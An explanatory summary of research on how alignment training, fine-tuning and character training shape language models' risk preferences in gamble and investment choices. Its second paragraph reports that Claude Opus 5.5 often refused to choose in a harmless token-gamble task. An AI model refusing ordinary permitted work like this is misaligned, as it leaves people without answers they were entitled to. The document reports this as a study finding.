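Training a model to be a good assistant seems to make it more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How AI Alignment Shapes the Risk Preferences of LLMs*, studied 30 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty shifted them towards risk aversion. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, in which lower scores mean more caution. After training to follow instructions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 26.9 to 22.7 and Llama-3.1-8B's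 fell from 27.8 to 25.6, but all four scores are within the test's "average" band.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and looked for the sure amount at which each model stopped gambling. A risk-neutral model would switch at about 9.5 on their scale. Newer GPT models came closer to that value, with GPT-4.1 switching at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other leading models, and Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to choose.

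The GPT models may have shifted partly because they became more skilled. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models more often calculate the expected value and follow it. Their evidence is that older models were closer to risk-neutral when asked to explain their reasoning or when shown all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. An older model that looks risk-averse may just be worse at working out what the gamble is worth.

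When choosing a fund for teachers' pensions, Opus 5 calculated that the gamble had the higher expected return but still chose the safe fund, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain its caution. It said retirees could not easily absorb a shortfall, though a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its choice. Risk attitudes also varied with the stakes. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid risk when it was worth $10 million on average.

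Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse when choosing between investments. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. If Mikaelson's explanation is right, this restriction would make them look more cautious than they would with time to calculate.

Developers can also set a risk attitude deliberately. Wang, Li and Chen generated choices from a chosen utility function and trained models to prefer them. Across six such functions, the trained version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched 91–98% of new choices. Putting up to 40 examples in the prompt, without training, did not work. The training mainly changed the models' attitude to financial risk and had much smaller effects on health, social and ethical risks. Some shifts are tiny even on the trained task. In *Evaluating and Aligning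 Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), training a model to match risk-seeking people moved one of its fitted risk parameters only from 0.9957 to 1.0066.

Describing a risk attitude to a model can work better than training it on examples of that attitude. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, some models learned from worked examples of cautious choices. Others learned to imitate a copy of themselves whose prompt described a risk-averse character. The researchers then changed the format of the choices, for example by replacing probabilities with words such as "likely". The best versions of two Qwen models trained with descriptions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on examples. On two Gemma models, however, the examples worked at least as well.

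When the researchers removed the list of options and let the models divide a budget freely, those trained on examples often staked all of it on the gamble. After training on the description, the larger Gemma model instead turned down gambles that someone with the intended risk attitude would accept. Training on the description also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.
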